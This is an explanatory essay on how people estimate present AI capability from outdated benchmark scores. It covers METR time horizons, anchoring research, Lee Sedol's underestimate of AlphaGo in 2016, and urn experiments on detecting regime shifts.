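# Assessing AI capabilities after surprising jumps: past performance, reputation and outdated benchmarks

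## How past results become an estimate of present ability

A capability estimate is a judgement of what an AI system can do now. Nobody can observe ability directly, so an assessor sees a system perform some tasks and infers how it would perform others. People also base their estimates on test scores, the record of earlier systems, reputation and analogy. Where ability changes slowly, old evidence is almost as useful as new. But AI systems have lately improved so fast that a score only a few months old can describe a system well behind the best, and an assessor who relies on it will underestimate current ability. People also make the opposite error, when one startling result leads them to credit a system with more ability than the result supports. Both errors predate AI, and governments have made them in judging each other's weapons.

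### The chain from a system to a belief about it

Somebody's belief about a system depends on five things, each of which can go out of date separately: the system, the settings in which testers run it, the test, the published score, and how a reader uses that score.

A much-quoted measure called the time horizon shows how. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR times software engineers on a set of tasks, runs each AI model on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity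 of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. At p = 1/2 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). A horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an engineer an hour. It does not mean that the model can work unattended for an hour, a misreading that *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns against. The human times are also softer than they look: for 29% of the 228 tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's value instead.

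The system being tested changes most visibly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates for several models at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given date: 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The 4-minute score is still correct for GPT-4, but it is an outdated result as a description of what AI can do, because other systems have since surpassed GPT-4. Lee lists only models that the public can use. Companies also have unreleased models, so "the frontier" can mean either the most capable public models or the most capable models overall.

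An old score can mislead even about the model that was tested. Elicitation is the choice of prompts, tools, computing budget and settings that testers use to draw out what a model can do. It includes the harness, the software that manages a model's tools, memory and turns during a test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports on its data page *METR Time Horizons* that METR runs each task about eight times, mostly in one standard harness, which METR altered slightly for o1. A better harness may raise the score of an unchanged model. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus thinks that much of the recent advance probably comes from code interpreters, verification and harnesses rather than from larger models, though he gives no measurement that separates the two. Whichever contributed more, a score obtained with last year's tools may understate what the same model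 can do with this year's.

A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that it can no longer tell them apart or set an upper limit on their ability. Lee explains that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it solves to estimate the model's ability from both sides. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and the confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Writing about a later model, Claude Mythos, Marcus objects that the tasks leave plenty of headroom if one requires 80% success. That is a fair point about the tasks, but the 50% figure measures something different. A test can also be current but cover the wrong kind of work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

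Once a score is public, people can repeat it without its conditions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The 80% figure is about the same as for older models. Readers may remember either "nearly five hours" or "under half an hour", and both are accurate figures from the same test.

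Readers use the number in different ways. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors poring over METR's chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off, or for confirmation of what they already believed. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that people take the chart to mean office workers will soon be replaced, although the tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents. Readers who do this overestimate what AI can do. People can also underestimate a system because they tried it once, saw it fail, and kept that impression for a year. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, observed in 1974 that people feel sure of a prediction when it fits the description they have, even if that description is "scanty, unreliable, or outdated".

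### Anchoring

Anchoring, a term from psychology, should be defined strictly as the influence of a starting number on a later estimate beyond what that number's relevance justifies. An old score is relevant to present ability and ought to influence the estimate, so influence alone is no sign of bias. An estimate that turns out too low therefore doesn't by itself show that the assessor was anchored on the old score.

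In their classic demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that received 10 and 45 in the group that received 65. Since the wheel carries no information about the United Nations, the whole 20-point gap counts as anchoring under the strict definition. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

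Later work has confirmed anchoring in general but has given less support to the wheel experiment. The Many Labs project (Klein et al., 2014, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*) repeated a set of well-known experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Its four anchoring questions asked for the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. Participants saw a figure that was far too low or far too high, then gave their own estimate. The two groups' estimates differed by 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, depending on the question, and the difference was statistically significant in every sample. But these questions came from a 1995 study by Jacowitz and Kahneman, and their figures looked like information, unlike a number from a spun wheel.

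*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. It also finds evidence that the effect is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number or when participants have incentives. The finding on incentives is in tension with the 1974 result on payment. The essay *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* describes two experiments in which researchers rolled dice in front of participants and then asked them at what price they would sell goods. Neither experiment found any anchoring. The mechanism is also in doubt. Tversky and Kahneman supposed that people start from the number and adjust too little. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this account in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* and found no evidence of the one-way adjustment it requires.

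Anchoring is well supported for numbers that look relevant, as old AI scores do, so it plausibly influences how people assess AI. This influence is hard to prove because an old score may deserve some weight. A researcher would have to give two groups the same information with different starting numbers, or work out independently how much weight the old score deserved.

### Other reasons for a low estimate

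An assessor may lack the newer results. In November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, based on internal data that included unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found progress on Anthropic's index of benchmarks to be 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It adds that a recent Anthropic document had given a figure of 1.7, and that METR attributed the difference to the unreleased models. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that on public models alone one could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos. Outsiders who argued this were not necessarily anchored to past results, because the evidence against their view was not public.

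A cautious estimate can also reflect a reasonable prior, the belief an assessor holds before new evidence arrives. Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours was twice the figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Someone who expected steady growth might have predicted eight or nine hours. Because the interval around the new result ran from 5 to 66 hours, that person could sensibly settle on ten. METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The essay on anchoring defends the Many Labs participants in a similar way. The figures they saw moved their answers most on daily births, which few people know anything about, and least on the distance to New York. People would produce the same pattern if they relied more on a hint when they knew less.

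An assessor can know the recent scores, weigh them sensibly and still be wrong about the rate of improvement. This happened to people who follow the scores for a living. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, according to Zvi, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate was about 2 times, with a range from 1.3 to 3. Outsiders cannot fully check that result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Newer data would not necessarily fix this kind of error, because an assessor who projects forward from the latest score at the wrong rate will soon be wrong again.

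### Correcting an old score for its age

If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, an assessor can bring an old value up to date with one line of arithmetic:

present value = old value × 2^(elapsed time / doubling time)

A past time horizon can be projected to the present by multiplying it by 2 raised to the number of doublings since the measurement. Suppose the best model ten months ago had a time horizon of 60 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. At seven months per doubling, there have been 1.43 doublings, so the horizon is multiplied by 2.7 and the best model now should have a horizon of about 2.7 hours. At four months, there have been 2.5 doublings and the horizon should be about 5.7 hours. Both estimates are for today's best model, not the one measured ten months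 ago, which has not improved since.

Compounding is better done on paper, because people do it badly in their heads. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, which equals 40,320. The median answer was 512. A second group saw the same numbers in descending order, and their median answer was 2,250.

Lee's figures allow a rough check of the formula. Starting from o1's 40 minutes, a seven-month doubling time predicts 88 minutes for GPT-5 eight months later, and a four-month doubling time predicts 160. METR measured about 180. Both estimates were too low, but an assessor who assumed no change from 40 minutes would have been wrong by a factor of more than four.

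The range around the estimate has to widen as the estimate rises, because the correction adds a second source of error to the one already in the old score. METR says that its error bars have historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction, and more for recent models. The original 60 minutes might therefore stand for anything from 30 minutes to 2 hours. If the low end grows at the slow rate and the high end at the fast rate, the present value lies between about 1.3 and 11 hours, so a fourfold range has become a more than eightfold one. Those are extremes, since both errors would have to fall the same way. Uncertainty about the rate also grows with the age of the score:

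| Age of a 60-minute score | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 1.4 |
| 10 months | 2.7 hours | 5.7 hours | 2.1 |
| 20 months | 7.2 hours | 32 hours | 4.4 |

Even this assumes that the true rate lies between the two candidates and stays constant. METR found that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed. If the same speedup applied to time horizons, a four-month doubling time would become two months, and the ten-month-old score would correspond to 32 hours instead of 5.7. Applying it to time horizons is a guess, because the finding rests on a different index. The scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are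 tenfold gains. A doubling time measured on the easier part of the scale may therefore be too short for the harder part.

When people estimate a range by intuition, they tend to make it too narrow. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but the true value fell outside about 30% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this partly to anchoring, in which people start from their best guess and adjust too little in either direction. *The Customer Is the Builder* instead calculates a range for time horizons by refitting the trend to 10,000 random resamplings of the models and reporting the spread of the resulting paths. This range reflects variation among the models but not any uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks.

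A corrected score also applies only to the success rate and kind of task that the original measured. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the 80% horizon about two doublings behind the 50% horizon, or a quarter as long, but Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was nearly eleven times its 80% horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real research tasks AI completes at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, the formula can estimate a benchmark score well and still overstate what the system does at work.

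## Lee Sedol's estimate of AlphaGo before their 2016 match

An assessor needs some idea of how fast a system has improved to bring an old score up to date. In February 2016, Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, forecast the result of his match against AlphaGo, a program from the London company Google DeepMind. He had the records of five games AlphaGo had won against a weaker professional the previous October, but almost no idea how fast it had improved since. He expected to win easily and lost four games to one.

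### The October games and the forecasts

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo chose its moves. A policy network proposed promising moves, a value network estimated who would win from a given position, and a search procedure used both networks to look ahead.

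From 5 to 9 October 2015, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional (the top rank is 9 dan). The British Go Association's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* describes two matches of five games each. In the morning games, each player had an hour, followed by overtime at 30 seconds a move. The afternoon games were in overtime from the first move. AlphaGo won the formal morning match 5–0 but the informal afternoon match only 3–2, according to a University of Alberta course page. DeepMind kept the matches secret until 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published its paper online.

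On 22 February Lee told reporters in Seoul that he expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. According to CTV News' *Human champion confident of beating computer in ancient Chinese game*, he reasoned that the October match had shown AlphaGo to be "a few levels lower" than he was, and that it had not had enough time to improve. He was more cautious about the longer run, saying that in a year or two "it will be really hard to guess the results". Another version of the same Associated Press story, Youkyung Lee's (2016) *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*, describes AlphaGo as only "slightly lower". The difference may come from translation, but it matters because a slightly weaker program needs much less improvement to catch up.

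Most professionals agreed with Lee. A Google DeepMind press release (2016) collected their forecasts. Ke Jie, a leading Chinese player, and Lee Changho, a Korean 9-dan, expected Lee Sedol to win. Kang Dongyoon, another 9-dan, thought AlphaGo would win some games but lose the match. According to *Artificial Intelligence versus Lee Sedol* (2016), about 75 to 85% of voters in nearly all polls backed Lee Sedol on the eve of the first game.

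By 8 March, Lee had become a little less sure. The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo* (2016) reports that he said that day the program imitated human intuition "a little bit", and that he doubted his predicted score. He still expected to win, but Yoon (2016), in *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m*, quotes him as saying that he might lose a game through "a human mistake". AlphaGo won the first three games, on 9, 10 and 12 March. Lee won the fourth on 13 March, and AlphaGo won the last on 15 March. In *8 years later* (2024), Lee wrote that he had underestimated the program and had expected an easy victory.

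### Judging a player through a common opponent

Lee and AlphaGo had never met, so the forecasters compared them through Fan. Their reasoning seems to have run roughly as follows:

1. The five published games show how strong AlphaGo is.
2. AlphaGo won them against a 2-dan professional, so it is stronger than that rank.
3. Lee, a 9-dan with 18 international titles, is far stronger than Fan, and he also plays better than AlphaGo did in those games.
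4. Therefore Lee will win.

The conclusion about AlphaGo in March doesn't follow from evidence about the program in October unless any improvement in between was too small to matter. Yoo Changhyuk, head coach of the Korean national team, stated this condition in Google DeepMind's release. He said Lee would win easily if AlphaGo was still at about the level it had shown against Fan, but nobody knew how much progress it had made since. In the same release, Lee said he had heard that AlphaGo was "getting stronger", but he thought five months were too few for the improvement to matter.

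The comparison through Fan was also weak because a 5–0 result sets a rough lower limit on the winner's strength but no upper limit. A player with a 55% chance in each game would sweep five games about 5% of the time, and a player far better than Lee would sweep them almost every time. Fan was in effect a saturated benchmark. Kang mentioned people who said Fan was too weak to reveal AlphaGo's true level, but Kang thought the games had shown enough.

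To set an upper limit on AlphaGo's strength, the forecasters had to look beyond the score. They could consider Fan's two informal wins, although those came in very fast games, and the moves themselves. Anders Kierulf, an amateur 3-dan, went through the professional commentaries before the March match. In *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, he lists several faults: AlphaGo made some outright mistakes, followed standard patterns where the position called for something else, and seemed to undervalue the initiative. He was confident that the October version was weaker than Lee. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it didn't settle how strong the March version would be.

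### The reputation of earlier programs

Go programs had long been weak. Before AlphaGo, the best had reached strong amateur level. Silver and colleagues list the open-source program Pachi at amateur 2 dan, far below professional 2 dan. Rémi Coulom, who developed the leading program Crazy Stone, had guessed a machine would need "maybe ten years" to beat a top player without a handicap. Ke Jie had thought it would take at least that long.

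This reputation probably lowered estimates of AlphaGo by making its errors look like the familiar failings of computers. Toby Manning, who refereed the October match, said in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that Go software typically plays sensible moves and then "suddenly loses the plot", but that AlphaGo did not play like that and he could not tell from the moves which player was the computer. The reputation probably also made fast improvement seem unlikely. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who had solved draughts, pointed to chess, where IBM's Deep Blue began beating grandmasters regularly in 1989 and took eight more years to beat the world champion. He thought AlphaGo might need another year or two, and he expected Lee to win.

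Neither Lee nor the other professionals cited the weakness of older programs as the reason for their February forecasts, so we can only infer that it influenced them. Later experiments on reputation test the effect more directly. By then there was also good reason to distrust the old record, since AlphaGo had won 494 of 495 games against other programs and still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when it gave that program four free moves at the start. Because AlphaGo was so far ahead of earlier programs and trained by a different method, it was unlikely to improve at their pace.

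### How much AlphaGo changed in five months

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes AlphaGo Fan, the October version, from AlphaGo Lee, the March version. The two used similar methods, but DeepMind enlarged both networks for the March version and trained them for longer. The October value network learned from games that the policy network played against itself without looking ahead. For March, it learned from fast games played by the whole program, including its search, because these were better games. DeepMind repeated this process several times, using games from each stronger program to train the next. New chips also let the program evaluate positions faster during its search.

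DeepMind gives AlphaGo Fan a rating of 3,144 and AlphaGo Lee a rating of 3,739 on the Elo scale, a system that chess and Go players use to compare strength. Ratings come from game results, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the expected score of A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

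A score of 1 means winning every game, and 0 means losing every game. The Seoul match gave the second player 7.5 points in compensation, and the half point ruled out draws, so E is A's chance of winning. That chance is 50% when the ratings are equal and 76% when A leads by 200 rating points, which the 2017 paper rounds to 75%.

AlphaGo Lee's lead over AlphaGo Fan was 3,739 − 3,144 = 595 points, so the calculation is

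(3,144 − 3,739) / 400 = −1.4875

10^(−1.4875) ≈ 0.0325

E ≈ 1 / 1.0325 ≈ 0.97

The March version would therefore beat the October version in about 97 out of 100 games. Lee did not have this figure, because DeepMind published the ratings 19 months after the match. The ratings also come mainly from an internal tournament in which each program had five seconds a move. The gap might have been different with two hours per player, as in the Seoul match.

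AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739 is only roughly comparable with human ratings, such as the figure of about 3,700 that the World Economic Forum (2017) gives for Ke Jie, by then the best human player. Elo ratings are meaningful only among players connected by games, and DeepMind's ratings come mostly from games between programs. Only AlphaGo's matches against Fan and Lee, which DeepMind included to tie the scale to human play, link these ratings to human ones.

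The 595-point gap can more safely be used to find where Lee's forecast went wrong. His prediction of 5–0 or 4–1 averages 4.5 wins in five games, which implies a 90% chance of winning each game, or odds of 9 to 1. On the Elo scale, a 595-point improvement by the opponent divides a player's odds by 10^1.4875, or about 31. If Lee's prediction was right for the October version, the improvement cut his odds from 9 to 0.29, giving him a 23% chance in each game and 1.1 expected wins in five. He won one game. Five games are far too few to confirm this calculation, the ratings already include the Seoul result, and a gap between two related programs may be smaller against a human. But the result is consistent with the view that Lee judged the October games about correctly and that nearly all of his error came from his assumptions about the following five months.

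### Whether Lee should have known better

The result is strong evidence against Lee's forecast. If he had really had a 90% chance of winning each game, he would have won at most one of the five games only about once in 2,000 matches. The result is much weaker evidence against the view that the players were equal, since Lee would then have won at most one game about 19% of the time.

At least one expert did give even odds. Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance in January, Scientific American reports. Her first reaction to the challenge had been that the programmers "must have no idea how strong the top player was". She changed her mind after hearing more about AlphaGo, though she also knew first-hand how strong Lee Sedol was. She did not say what she had heard, so it is unclear whether Lee Sedol could have reached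 the same view from public sources. A list of questions that Google DeepMind expected from reporters includes one that attributes a 50:50 forecast to the company, but nobody from DeepMind gives that figure in the release.

Lee did have some public evidence that AlphaGo was improving. Google had picked both the opponent and the date, and Lee Changho inferred that DeepMind must think it had a chance. The *Nature* paper described the training in enough detail for Kierulf to list ways of extending it, such as training the value network on 100 million positions instead of 30 million, or with more computing power. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said before the match that a new version took four to six weeks to train, according to *Artificial Intelligence versus Lee Sedol*. At that rate, five months would allow three to five successive rounds of training. A human professional can't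 do anything comparable in that time, and Lee had only played human opponents.

None of this showed how much stronger the program would get with each round. Kierulf treated the October and March versions as different players and expected the March one to be "significantly stronger", but he still bet that Lee would win the match, losing a game or two.

Lee could reasonably think himself the favourite, but he had much less reason to expect to lose at most one game, because for that he would have had to know that AlphaGo had improved very little. Yoo had the same public evidence and drew the better conclusion, adding in the Korean text of his comment that the result was therefore hard to predict. It is impossible to say whether anchoring also affected Lee's estimate.

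### How opinion moved during the match

The forecasts reversed after AlphaGo won the first two games. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Lee described himself after the second game as "quite speechless" and admitted that he had not found AlphaGo's weaknesses. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), a public forecasting question with 571 participants, closed a few hours before the third game with 98% for AlphaGo. The forecast was that high partly because AlphaGo needed only one win from the remaining three games, which it would have had an 87.5% chance of getting even if each game were a coin toss.

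After AlphaGo won the first two games, the 73 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave Lee a 25% chance of winning at least one. If the games are independent, this implies that AlphaGo had about a 91% chance in each, since 0.91³ is about 0.75. Someone who began by treating every winning rate as equally likely, and counted only AlphaGo's two wins, would have given Lee a 50% chance. The forecasters may have overreacted to those wins, but they had also seen how well AlphaGo played. Lee went on to win the fourth game, but that is only weak evidence that 25% was too low.

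Lee lost the third game and with it the match. According to Science News' *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go*, the only question left was whether AlphaGo would win all five games. In the fourth game, Lee played a move, the 78th of the game, that the commentator Michael Redmond called brilliant. AlphaGo replied with a mistake and later resigned. Yoon (2016), in *Lee Se-dol shows AlphaGo beatable*, took the win as proof that people could beat the program. In Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), the Korean commentator Song Taegon expected a much closer fifth game now that Lee could read AlphaGo better. The fifth game did stay close to the end, but AlphaGo won it. The fourth game showed that AlphaGo could go badly wrong in some positions, but it was weak evidence that the two players were equal, because AlphaGo had won the first three games.

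After the last game, Lee said AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans", as DW's *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* (2016) reports. He had just beaten it once, so this was a fair judgement of the program he had played. By January 2017, DeepMind had a new version, AlphaGo Master, which won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals. Silver and colleagues rate it at 4,858, which is 1,119 points above the version Lee had faced.

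## Experiments on how people revise an estimate when conditions change

Lee Sedol could not know how likely AlphaGo was to improve in five months, or how much its October games revealed, so it is hard to say how far his estimate differed from what the evidence warranted. In a laboratory, researchers can tell participants both things, calculate the correct estimate and compare it with the participants' answers. In these experiments, people revise their estimates in the right direction, but they distinguish too little between reliable and unreliable evidence, and between conditions that change often and conditions that rarely do. As a result, they underreact in some situations, revising their estimates less than the evidence warrants, and overreact in others.

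### Two urns and a hidden switch

A regime shift is a change in the process that produces the evidence, so that old records no longer describe it. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) give two business examples. In the late 1970s the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its dominance of the American market. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese manufacturers moving to an X-ray method of making semiconductors and put significant resources into it, but the industry did not switch. Such cases have many causes, so Massey and Wu built a much simpler version of the problem.

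Participants watched a computer draw coloured balls from an urn, one at a time, in rounds of ten draws. Each round began with a red urn, which held mostly red balls. Before every draw, including the first, the computer might switch to a blue urn, which held mostly blue balls, and it then used that urn for the rest of the round. Participants saw each ball but not the urn it came from. After each ball, they stated the probability that the computer had switched.

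Two numbers determine how much a ball should change that probability. The first, q, is the chance of a switch before each draw. The second, d, is the diagnosticity of a ball, which measures how many times more likely a draw from the blue urn is to be blue than a draw from the red urn. If the red urn is 90% red and the blue urn 90% blue, d is 9. If the urns are split 60 to 40, d is only 1.5, because 40% of the balls in the red urn are blue. Both numbers stayed on the screen throughout the round.

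### The correct estimate

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the correct answer. Let P be the probability, after the previous ball, that the computer has switched. Before the next ball appears, this becomes

P′ = P + (1 − P)q

because the computer had either switched already or does so now. The ball then changes the odds:

after a blue ball, new odds = d × P′ / (1 − P′)

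after a red ball, new odds = (1/d) × P′ / (1 − P′)

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

For example, a round might start at P = 0 with two blue balls, where d = 9 and q = 0.1. Before the first ball, P′ is 0.1, so the odds are 0.111. The first ball multiplies the odds by 9, to 1, which is a probability of 50%. Before the second ball, P′ rises to 0.55 and the odds to 1.22. The second ball multiplies the odds by 9 again, to 11, which is a probability of about 92%.

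Now take the same two balls with d = 1.5 and q = 0.01. The first ball raises the probability from 1% to about 1.5%. The possibility of another switch takes it to 2.5%, and the second ball to about 4%. The participant has seen exactly the same thing in both cases, yet a switch is very likely in one and very unlikely in the other. Other values give the following probabilities after two blue balls:

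| Chance of a switch before each draw (q) | d = 1.5 | d = 3 | d = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 11% | 48% |
| 5% | 17% | 40% | 83% |
| 10% | 31% | 59% | 92% |
| 20% | 52% | 78% | 97% |

Massey and Wu's system-neglect hypothesis was that people pay attention mainly to the balls, and too little to how reliable the balls are and how often the urn changes. Suppose someone sees two blue balls and says 50% in both of the worked cases. That answer is 42 points too low when d = 9 and q = 0.1, an underreaction, and 46 points too high when d = 1.5 and q = 0.01, an overreaction.

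The formula also shows that a record goes out of date even without new evidence. If nobody looks at the balls, the chance that the urn has changed after t draws is 1 − (1 − q)^t. After ten draws, this chance is 18% if q is 2% and 65% if q is 10%. Anyone who relies on an old record, as Lee did, is in effect assuming that q is small.

### How people answered

The first study had 40 participants at the University of Chicago. The median participant had taken three courses in mathematics or statistics. Each completed 18 rounds, with q set at 2, 5, 10 or 20% and d at 1.5, 3 or 9. Each estimate could earn them up to 10 cents, or lose them up to 10 cents if they were confident and wrong. They made $11.62 on average, but would have made $14.23 by applying Bayes' rule.

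Massey and Wu measured each reaction by comparing the change in a participant's estimate with the change Bayes' rule required, starting from that participant's own previous estimate. An estimate that was already too low therefore had more room to rise, and the earlier error was not counted twice. After a blue ball, the median rise was 8.4 percentage points, while Bayes' rule required 15.8. People underreacted in 11 of the 12 combinations of q and d. This is consistent with system neglect, which predicts where people underreact more or less but not how strongly they react overall.

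With the highest q and d, participants raised their estimates by 11.6 points when they should have raised them by 23.1. With the lowest, they raised them by 2.2 points instead of 5.6. The shortfall was much larger in the first case, as system neglect predicts. But participants made half the required change in the first case and only about two-fifths in the second, which does not fit the hypothesis.

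Massey and Wu provide better evidence with a statistical model that estimates which values of q and d would make Bayes' rule reproduce participants' answers. By their estimates, participants behaved as if a 2% chance of a switch were 3.4% and a 20% chance were 10%, so a tenfold difference shrank to a threefold one. They treated a d of 1.5 as about 2.1 and a d of 9 as about 5.5. Participants noticed that the conditions differed but adjusted far too little.

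Careless answers could produce a similar pattern. When the correct answer is near 100%, almost every slip is downwards and looks like underreaction. Massey and Wu therefore ran a second study, with 32 students, in which they chose the balls so that the correct final answer was always between about 40 and 60%. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones give 41% when d is 1.5 and q is 5%, as does the order red, red, blue, red, blue, red when d is 4 and q is 15%. Random slips alone should have produced similar errors in both cases. Instead, the students tended to give higher answers when the balls seemed to show a change but d and q were low. For 29 of the 32 students, most comparisons between conditions went in the direction that system neglect predicts.

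In a third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball instead of stating a probability. They changed their predictions 42% more often than Bayes' rule would have, so this time they overreacted overall. Massey and Wu suggest, but did not test, that people may shift a number too cautiously because they start from their last answer, whereas a choice between red and blue allows no small adjustments. If so, someone assessing AI might be slow to raise a numerical forecast but quick to announce that everything has changed.

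The third study also recorded how strong the evidence was when students first predicted blue. In every condition, they should have predicted blue once the blue urn was more likely than the red. With the highest q and d, they waited until the probability of a switch was 90% on average, while with the lowest they predicted blue at 11%. The 90% somewhat exaggerates their slowness, because with such reliable balls a single blue one raises the probability from 20% to about 70%, so even a perfect predictor would overshoot 50%. Such jumps can't explain the 11%, but some students may have occasionally guessed blue simply because 40% of the balls in the red urn were blue.

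### Strength and weight of evidence

System neglect grew out of two older findings that seem to contradict each other. Ward Edwards reported in 1968 that people revise their beliefs more slowly than Bayes' rule requires, which is called conservatism. Kahneman and Tversky found that people also draw overconfident conclusions from small samples. In 1992 Dale Griffin and Tversky proposed that both errors have the same cause. They argued that people give too much importance to the strength of evidence (how extreme it looks) and too little to its weight (how reliable it is).

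Massey and Wu illustrate this with a coin that is biased 70 to 30, either towards heads or towards tails. The evidence for a bias towards heads depends on the number of heads minus the number of tails, and each extra head multiplies the odds by 70/30. Four heads in five flips is a difference of three, which turns even odds into a 93% chance that the coin is biased towards heads. A run of 32 heads in 60 flips is a difference of four, which raises the chance to 97%. Yet most people find the short run more convincing. It has more strength, since 80% of its flips were heads, but less weight.

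On this account, people revise their beliefs too little when evidence is reliable but looks unremarkable, and too much when it looks striking but is unreliable. Edwards's data already contained a hint of this, since people revised too much when his urns were nearly alike, split 55 to 45.

### Replications and other explanations

Practice under the same conditions improved people's performance only a little. In the first study the conditions changed after every round, so participants had little chance to get used to any of them. In *Learning to Detect Change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) gave each of 240 participants a single combination of q and d for 20 rounds, and told them after each round when the switch had happened. Participants earned 84.2% of what they would have earned by following Bayes' rule in the first four rounds, and 86.6% in the last four. The pattern of underreaction and overreaction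 was weaker than in the 2005 study but persisted to the end.

People improved mainly in conditions where the balls were reliable signals. They improved less where a red ball often came right after a blue one, which made the blue one look like a false alarm. This inconsistency accounted for 40% of the variation in learning among the 12 conditions, though 12 is a small number to support that conclusion. If the finding holds more widely, people who follow a noisy field won't necessarily learn from experience how to weigh its results.

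*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, a recent paper by Wang, Wu and Wu in *eLife*, repeated the task while scanning participants' brains. It reports three experiments with 30 people in each. In the main one, participants treated chances of 1, 5 and 10% as if they were about 4, 5 and 7%. They treated a d of 1.5 as about 2 and a d of 9 as about 3.5. This agrees well with the 2005 result, although George Wu is an author of both papers and of the learning study.

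In the scans, the strength of the evidence for a switch was linked to activity in a network of frontal and parietal regions. The stated probability of a switch was linked to activity in other regions, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain. One reviewer objected that this probability tends to rise with every draw, so brain activity that merely changed with time could be mistaken for activity related to the probability. The authors added an analysis that controls for time. Knowing which regions are active doesn't explain why people underrate the differences between conditions.

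The same reviewer suggested several other reasons why they might. Participants may have combined the values on the screen with their own sense of what was typical in the experiment. Someone who expects q to be about 5% will raise a stated 1% and lower a stated 10%, much as these participants did. People are also bad at reasoning with numerical probabilities, and some may have ignored the figures or moved their answers towards 50%. The reviewer argued that any of these habits would look like system neglect, so the data do not establish that inattention is the cause.

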